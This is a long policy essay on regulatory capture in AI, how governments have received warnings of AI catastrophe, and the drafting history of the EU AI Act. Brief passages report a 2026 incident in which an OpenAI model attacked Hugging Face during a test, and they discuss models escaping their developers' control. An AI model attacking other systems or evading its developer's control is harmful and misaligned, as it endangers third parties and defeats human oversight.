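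## How established companies shape early rules

In 2023, industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington, according to figures cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Legislators with little time for AI therefore hear mostly from people with a financial interest in the result. Some opponents of early regulation fear that established companies will use this access to get rules that protect them from competitors, and then defend those rules for as long as they can.

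### Compliance costs and small rivals

Suppose a law makes every AI developer pay for an annual audit and a few compliance staff, at a fixed cost of $2 million a year. That is 20 cents per subscriber for a firm with 10 million subscribers and $200 per subscriber for a firm with 10,000. If both charge $1,000 a year, compliance takes 0.02 per cent of the large firm's revenue and 20 per cent of the small firm's.

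The small firm may have to raise its prices or close. If the large firm then gains customers who bring in more than $2 million in profit, it's better off with the law. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it explains why a company might lobby for a rule that costs it money.

The effect depends on the cost being fixed, since a fee of 20 cents per subscriber would take the same share of revenue from both firms. It also depends on what companies already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because competitors would then have to adopt them while the large companies avoided extra spending.

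For developers of frontier models, $2 million is only 0.2 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant at that scale. The sum is more worrying for a start-up that builds hiring software on someone else's model.

### Stigler's theory, and the bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can do things for an industry that companies can't legally do for themselves, such as keeping newcomers out. Each company in a small industry has a lot to gain from such a rule, while a customer who pays a few dollars more has little reason to fight it.

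Stigler's theory leaves out people who want a rule for moral reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how they can end up supporting the same rule as people who want it for profit. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on religious grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also suited the bootleggers.

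The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this account to AI safety in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who warn of catastrophe as the Baptists. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also had an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make him wrong. Wei and colleagues list him among the corporate figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

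His analogy also suggests where members of such a coalition might disagree. A safety researcher and an established company might both support licences for dangerous models. But a company trying to keep rivals out would also have a reason to want an expensive application process for harmless models, which the researcher would have no reason to want.

### Agencies that depend on the industry

Companies can also influence a rule after it becomes law. Suppose a new agency has to decide how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. If only a few companies have run such tests, the agency will probably ask them for advice and may adopt something close to their methods. Those methods may be the best available, but officials who have never built or tested a model would struggle to tell whether the companies had left out a test they expected their models to fail.

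*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise how little they know turn to the dominant companies for help. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that regulators and companies often belong to the same professional networks.

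Companies and regulators may also compete for the same staff. An expert at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be highly sought after by industry. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to antagonise a future employer. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Mistral was a start-up, so this influence isn't confined to the largest companies.

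Delaying regulation may make the regulator's position worse, even though an agency probably depends on industry most when it is new. Companies have more money for lobbying as they grow, and an agency can't train inspectors until it exists.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most of the interviews were in the United States, three were in the EU and one was in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

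| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings, at dinners and on panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or give them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information, or release only what helps them | 9 |
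| Status | Use their executives' prestige and reputation for expertise | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

In three interviews, experts described companies pushing for rules on individual uses of AI instead of on general-purpose systems. Such rules put more of the burden on the employer or bank that uses a model and less on the company that built it. Safety researchers who dislike laws organised around hiring and lending tend to blame a preoccupation with present harms, but model developers may also have encouraged that framing.

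Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured in this sense. Most of those who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them said companies were not yet seeking such protection because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products, which they have since done.

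The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. A list of suggestions can also prompt people to mention things they would otherwise leave out. The interviews also took place before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts had little evidence for judging enforcement.

### Altman's licensing proposal

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw a licence from a developer that broke safety standards. Critics thought this fit Stigler's theory, since the market leader was asking the government to control entry to the market. But Altman said he had future systems in mind and did not want to slow down small companies or open-source projects.

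A month later the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's draft AI Act. In 2022 the company had told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. It was trying to keep the law's strictest duties from applying to a product it already sold.

These positions are compatible, since someone can favour licences for a dangerous future model and think GPT-3 harmless. They also suited OpenAI commercially. The American proposal was a distant prospect, and Congress has not enacted it, while the European draft threatened to impose costs within a few years. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI's actions in Europe look more like an attempt to limit regulation than to use it against rivals.

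### Money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 AI companies and their investors were paying for campaigns on both sides of the argument, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor.

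Anthropic pledged $20 million in February to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Andreessen would presumably call this bootlegging, meaning support for regulation from those who stand to profit from it. But OpenAI's president was paying for the opposite campaign, so industry money was going to both sides.

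The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier models. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't clearly reject regulation. Other legislators may still have noticed that writing a state AI law could bring $8 million of advertising against them.

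Crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the November election, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). This is weaker evidence about AI money than it seems, because $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns was crypto money in a single Ohio race. But Leading the Future's affiliates also lost a Senate race in South Carolina after spending $4.8 million, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

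The AI networks' spending may have bought influence even though they lost close races. Shortly before the election, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White describes a strategy of giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners to buy or reward loyalty. A legislator in a safe seat has the same vote on an AI bill as any other legislator. The companies were also active in states, where many AI laws begin. CalMatters calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) that tech interests, including Google and Meta, provided at least 20 per cent of contributions to outside groups spending on California legislative races. The votes of the legislators they backed will be better evidence of influence than the election results.

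### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous ones (Quartz, 2026). It also urged Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Safety advocates objected that the bill fell well short of those aims.

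The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set out in California's SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not those on child safety or civil rights.

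Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Under Anthropic's draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

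The critics also disliked the testing arrangements in Anthropic's draft. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. *Regulatory Markets*, which proposed private regulators for AI in 2023, had warned of the same problem. It recommended that the government oversee them closely, which might mean watching five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators.

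The department also could not define what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would override many state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. The first American gene-splicing guidelines were similarly hard to update. Hashim feared that the bill could close off stronger regulation at a time when Congress seemed unusually willing to act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino defended a meaningful role for the courts because officials could abuse the power to halt models, but he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds. Mowshowitz answered that some AI accidents may be irreversible, so the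 government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

Hashim thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. That motive is self-interested, though people with no stake in the company might also want courts to restrain such an executive. Hashim still preferred the draft's provisions on company security to those in the FRONTIER Act. The draft never became law, so it is evidence of what a company asked for but not of what it could obtain.

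### Writing rules and preventing them

Big AI companies have more often fought binding rules than asked for them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory protection from competitors in recent decades. It warns that universities, lawyers, health-care providers and media companies might use such a regulator to protect themselves from AI, which would also be capture by established interests but would harm the AI companies.

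Lawmakers can also exempt small firms. California's heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, where $2 million in compliance costs would be 0.4 per cent of revenue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a bill under negotiation in the Senate would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Rules like these would be a poor way for those companies to keep start-ups out.

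The details a company lobbies for are better evidence of its aims than whether it says it supports regulation. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would oppose exemptions for small firms, ask for licences with costly paperwork, and defend the law against repeal. One that wanted to avoid regulation would ask for narrow definitions and a high burden of proof before the government could act. The first strategy would reduce the number of new companies entering the market, while the second would leave regulators without the power to stop a model they knew was dangerous.

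The evidence so far suggests that companies are trying to avoid regulation more than to shape it, but a company can do both by helping to write a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. Anthropic's critics accused it of doing this, whatever its intentions. Such a law could be harder to correct than having no federal law, because states could no longer experiment with stricter rules.

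The original fear of premature regulation was mostly that companies would write strict rules that keep rivals out, and the proposed remedy was to wait. But waiting doesn't stop a company that wants no rules at all, and it doesn't prevent a weak national law, since companies can propose one at any time.

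## How policymakers have interpreted warnings of catastrophe

Companies can offer officials money, jobs and expertise, while safety researchers can mostly offer just the argument that people could lose control of a very capable AI system or use one to kill on a huge scale. Part of the fear of premature regulation is that officials would act on a distorted version of this argument.

Officials can also understand the argument and still reject it. A better explanation might help an official who mistakenly thinks it depends on machines becoming conscious. But repeating the argument will probably do little to persuade one who understands it and considers the danger remote, or less pressing than China's progress.

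Since 2016, officials have responded to warnings of AI catastrophe by setting them aside, treating AI as a race to win, keeping only the parts that concern national security, or seeing "safety" as the other party's political cause. Only some of these responses came from misreading the warnings.

### The White House report of 2016

In 2016, about four months after the White House science office asked the public for views on AI, a committee of federal officials published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report said that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

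The committee understood the argument. Its members described how AI systems might design successively better ones until people could no longer understand or control the machines, and they named extinction as the worst outcome. Although they called this a "dystopian vision" and mentioned science fiction, they gave reasons for setting it aside.

One reason was that they thought AI as capable as people was at least decades away, and the covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. That is not far from Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance, so much of the disagreement was about how seriously to take a small chance.

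The committee also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI already caused, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This was a reasonable view while safety researchers were mainly asking for research. It doesn't hold for measures that are worthwhile only if the danger is real, such as requiring a licence to train a frontier model.

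MIRI, in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, called the result "very promising". The government had more or less taken its advice.

The clearest misreading in that inquiry came from Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, who told the White House that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. MIRI's submission had rejected that reading. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, so officials who gave the warnings little weight had good authority for doing so.

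President Obama expected plenty of notice before general artificial intelligence arrived. He told Wired that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show it developing, perhaps over three to five decades, and that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

### A race to win

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people at every mental task. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI the highest priority in defence procurement.

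The commission accepted safety researchers' warning that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful, but its recommendation did not mention the other half of the warning, that nobody knows how to control such a system.

It is much harder to show that the warnings caused the recommendation. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay that predicted a government AGI project and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The timing fits, but the recommendation cites no safety researcher, and Congress created the commission to study rivalry with China, so its members would probably have seen any important technology as a contest to win. China's government had also announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American companies were telling investors that AGI was close. Testimony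 from commissioners or early drafts might settle the question, but none seems to be public.

Officials can also understand a warning about AI and still choose to race. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its usual meaning in AI, making a system pursue what people intend, then whoever wrote this knew what worried safety researchers and decided that falling behind was worse. Safety researchers may think this a terrible judgement, but explaining alignment to the Pentagon again would not rebut it.

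### From safety to security

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and both dropped "Safety" from the name in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

| | Original mandate | Mandate after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test models for dangerous uses, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of human control | Concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse; leave out bias and free speech |
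| United States | Develop standards for safety, security and testing, and ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Test for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons; assess foreign models; resist burdensome foreign regulation |

These changes hurt people who work on present harms more than people who worry about catastrophe. The British mandate dropped bias, while both mandates kept weapons and cyberattacks, two of the main routes to mass casualties. This was nearly the opposite of what safety researchers may have feared, which was that officials would address unfair hiring and forget about pathogens.

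Britain and the United States treated the risk of losing control of AI differently. Peter Kyle, the British minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million programme of alignment research. The word "demonstrable" in the American mandate could delay work on this risk. Testers can show that a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but until recently they had only laboratory evidence that a model might escape its developer's control. Even so, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on controlling and understanding AI systems.

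The change of name looks like a deliberate choice of priorities, at least in Britain, rather than a misreading of the warnings. The British institute's research programme suggests that officials understood safety researchers had warned about more than misuse by criminals and hostile states.

### Safety as a party label

When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American institute's new name, he complained that people had used national security as cover for "censorship and regulations". Four months earlier, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce ideological bias.

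Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs, and it also told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. Republicans who took "safety" to include fairness rules had therefore read the order correctly, though they may have been wrong to assume that everyone who used the word wanted both. A researcher who studies whether models might resist shutdown, for example, could fairly say that this work has nothing to do with censorship.

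There is some evidence of a party divide in Congress on AGI. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one AI model to collect every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The post lists 21 members who take AGI seriously. Six of the ten Republicans on the list talk only or mainly about beating China, compared with one of the eleven Democrats and independents.

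The author calls the scores noisy, and a commenter pointed out that what politicians say can differ from how they vote. Elissa Slotkin, the only Democrat in the China group, later introduced a bill in March 2026 to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. Their knowledge of the technology may have made them worry, or they may have learned about it because they were already interested.

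The label has not stopped Republicans from responding to a specific event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security incident in which one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a Republican and a Democrat made a joint request for a briefing from OpenAI on behalf of a House subcommittee, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

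In 2016 Karnofsky feared that publicity would lead to bad regulation. So far these responses have mostly produced research, a proposal for public spending, narrower testing and fewer rules, and none has produced a strict law based on a misunderstanding. When warnings were ignored or only partly heard, the more common problem has been that no rule followed.

### The statement and summit of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and about a week later he announced an international summit.

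In a speech that October, Sunak described the warning much as its signatories might have. He listed terrorism and cyberattacks as risks and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. He declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and announced a safety institute to study it.

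As head of government, Sunak took nearly the same position MIRI had held in 2016, and he did so after hearing forceful warnings of catastrophe. This counts against the idea that attention to catastrophe must push officials into hasty rules, though it is only one case. Sunak had also met the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023, so his caution about regulating may partly reflect their influence.

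At the Bletchley Park summit in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It mentioned both deliberate misuse and unintended problems in keeping AI in line with human intentions. The declaration also covered bias and privacy, and it was not binding.

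### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

China's foreign ministry confirmed in May 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments scheduled the next exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help if a model escaped its developer and attacked computers in the other country, which might otherwise mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. But the Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

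The White House's name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not just for machines far cleverer than people. He dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two countries' official texts side by side, and they are almost the same apart from that term. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still has "AI".

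Trump could also agree to the AI communication channel with China without accepting the warning. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). The agreement resembles those that Stix and Maas recommended, in which people do the same thing for different reasons.

The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

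In a CNBC interview the next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described what may be the most important result. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. Later he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the second version would let an AI system choose targets by itself in a small operation. Bessent's words don't settle which version the leaders meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

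Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that people would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises cover what governments allow AI to do, but not the case that worries MIRI most, in which an AI system does something nobody allowed.

### What security officials believe

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people who work on American national security, having invited 350 through professional networks. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and more than 93 per cent had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, supported the work. The rest of the government may well think differently from these informed officials, who were willing to spend half an hour or more on the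 subject.

Respondents gave a median estimate of 33 per cent for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Some of that spread may come from the question, since "outside human control" could describe a model that briefly escapes a test or one that takes over a country. Only one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 per cent or more, so most respondents evidently thought a loss of control could occur without causing one. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

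Their other answers look more like the narrowed mandates of 2025. When choosing the three biggest threats to national security, 72 per cent included deliberate misuse by adversaries, and 39 per cent included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Ninety-six per cent wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In written answers, respondents agreed almost universally that their colleagues in the national security community underestimate how fast AI is improving, and many said the community lacks the expertise to check what companies tell it. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Some wanted to win the AI race, while others preferred to put resources into arms control, even if that meant less capable systems. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk".

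The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. Among those who gave both a limit and an estimate of the actual risk, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their limit and 39 per cent put it below. The 39 per cent had already considered the danger and estimated it, so safety researchers who want to change their minds will need new evidence about the size of the risk or the benefits of taking it.

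## The EU AI Act, from its 2021 draft to its 2026 amendment

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its officials had faulty products and unfair decisions in mind, and they wrote no duties aimed at the kind of model that now worries safety researchers most. Legislators added such duties before they passed the law in 2024. In 2026 they amended it, days before many of its main requirements were due to apply. The Act is therefore a good case for testing whether early rules or framings become hard to change.

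### Product-safety law for software

The Commission modelled the draft on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer states what a product is for and must meet broad safety requirements. European standards bodies write technical standards for meeting those requirements, and regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows the standards complies. An officially approved independent testing organisation, called a notified body, checks some riskier products before they go on sale.

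The draft sorted AI systems into tiers of risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems were allowed but had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, or if its maker intended it for a use listed in Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants. Chatbots mostly just had to tell people they were talking to a machine, and most other software had no new duties.

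According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft, Annex III contained only uses whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so soon. The Commission deliberately left out speculative dangers, so people who feared rules about poorly understood risks had little to object to. It could add further uses later, but only within areas Annex III already covered, so a new kind of danger would probably need new legislation.

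The Commission started preparatory work in 2018, three years before the draft, and held a public consultation in 2020 that drew 1,215 responses, most of which explicitly favoured a risk-based approach. Officials then compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. The options differed in how many systems the law would cover and how strictly. The Commission described its fundamental choices as "future-proof", but none of the options would have classified models by their capabilities.

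### Models without an intended purpose

Classifying software by its intended purpose works well when the software does one job. The maker of a CV-sorting program knows what employers will use it for and can test whether it sorts fairly. A large language model can sort CVs too, but it can also translate, write advertisements and answer questions about chemistry. Its developer may not intend any of the uses on the Act's high-risk list.

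Suppose a firm with ten employees builds a hiring tool on a big company's model. Under the 2021 draft, the small firm would have had to show that the tool met the requirements for high-risk systems, although only the big company knew what data it had trained the model on. Legislators could instead have made the big company responsible for every use its customers might find. Then almost every general-purpose model would have counted as high-risk, and its developer would have had to test it for exam marking, border control and every other use on the draft's high-risk list.

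Catastrophic risk fits this scheme even less well. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is misusing it, and no developer will name that as the intended purpose. No one intends a model to evade its developer's control either.

### The Council changes its mind

The draft needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. Slovenia held the Council's six-month rotating presidency in late 2021, and on 29 November it circulated a partial rewrite, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A new Article 52a stated that general-purpose AI systems had no intended purpose, and that putting one on the market should therefore trigger none of the Act's requirements.

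The clause's explanatory note, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), gave modest examples such as speech recognition and translation. A company that built such a system into a high-risk product would still have had duties. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues observed in *Proposed EU AI Act* (2022) that much of the Commission's text otherwise stayed largely the same.

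This clearly illustrates the fear of framing lock-in. The problem could arise without anyone misunderstanding the technology, because if duties depend on a system's intended purpose, the developer of a system with no intended purpose has no duties.

But France, which held the next presidency, proposed deleting the exemption in May 2022, less than six months after it was first proposed, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Under its proposal, developers of general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses would have to meet some of the requirements and help the companies that built on their systems to comply. France agreed that such systems were peculiar, but thought this called for tailored duties rather than an exemption. ChatGPT was released six months later, so its success cannot explain the change.

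EU governments agreed on their common position on 6 December 2022. The Council explained in a press release (*Council of EU*, 2022) that some high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose systems. A later implementing act would specify how they applied, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. This was a cautious way to regulate something few people understood, because it committed the EU to having rules but postponed writing them.

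The employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It also objected to leaving the definition of high-risk uses to a later act, because investors would face uncertainty until then. Postponing the details may therefore draw objections from some of the same people who oppose detailed rules now.

### ChatGPT and the fight over foundation models

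When ministers adopted that position, ChatGPT had been public for six days. Parliament was still working on its own text, so it had more time to react. In May 2023 two of its committees agreed on duties for "foundation models", which they defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data for bias, keep the model secure and register it in an EU database.

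These duties would have applied to a developer regardless of what its customers did with the model, which was new. Yet Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) described Parliament's text, adopted in June, as conceptually the same approach as the 2021 draft. Both descriptions are fair, because Parliament kept the bans and the list of high-risk uses, with changes, and added a separate set of duties for models, a kind of change political scientists would call layering.

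In the autumn, negotiators for the Council and Parliament worked on a version with stricter duties for more powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed it. In a joint paper of 18 November, they proposed a code of conduct for foundation models, with penalties only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They argued that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (quoted by Rinke, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*).

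Two and a half years after the first draft, three of the EU's largest governments used its framing to argue against rules for powerful models. This is the strongest evidence in the Act's history for the fear of framing lock-in, but it is hard to tell how much the framing mattered to them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies, and governments that wanted to protect those companies could have found another argument. They used one in the same paper, where they opposed "un-tested norms". That objection is close to the fear of premature regulation, and they could have made it to any draft.

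The Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter duties for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall. Negotiators began their final round on 6 December with the question still open and reached a deal on 8 December. The deal gave France, Germany and Italy a code, but only as a way to comply with binding duties.

| Date | Text | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
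| April 2021 | Commission's draft | None aimed at it |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's text | An explicit exemption |
| May 2022 | French presidency's text | Some high-risk duties, if the system might have a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk duties, with the details left to a later act |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for all foundation models, whatever their use |
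| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | A code of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for most models, and stricter ones for the most capable |

### What the most capable models' developers must do

Under the final Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. The duty to inform other companies partly solves the small hiring firm's problem. Developers who publish their models openly don't have to provide the documentation, unless the model is in the stricter class.

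That class consists of models with "systemic risk", normally those above the 10^25 threshold. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on a model. The preamble's examples include weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and failures of human control, as well as bias and disinformation.

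Developers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

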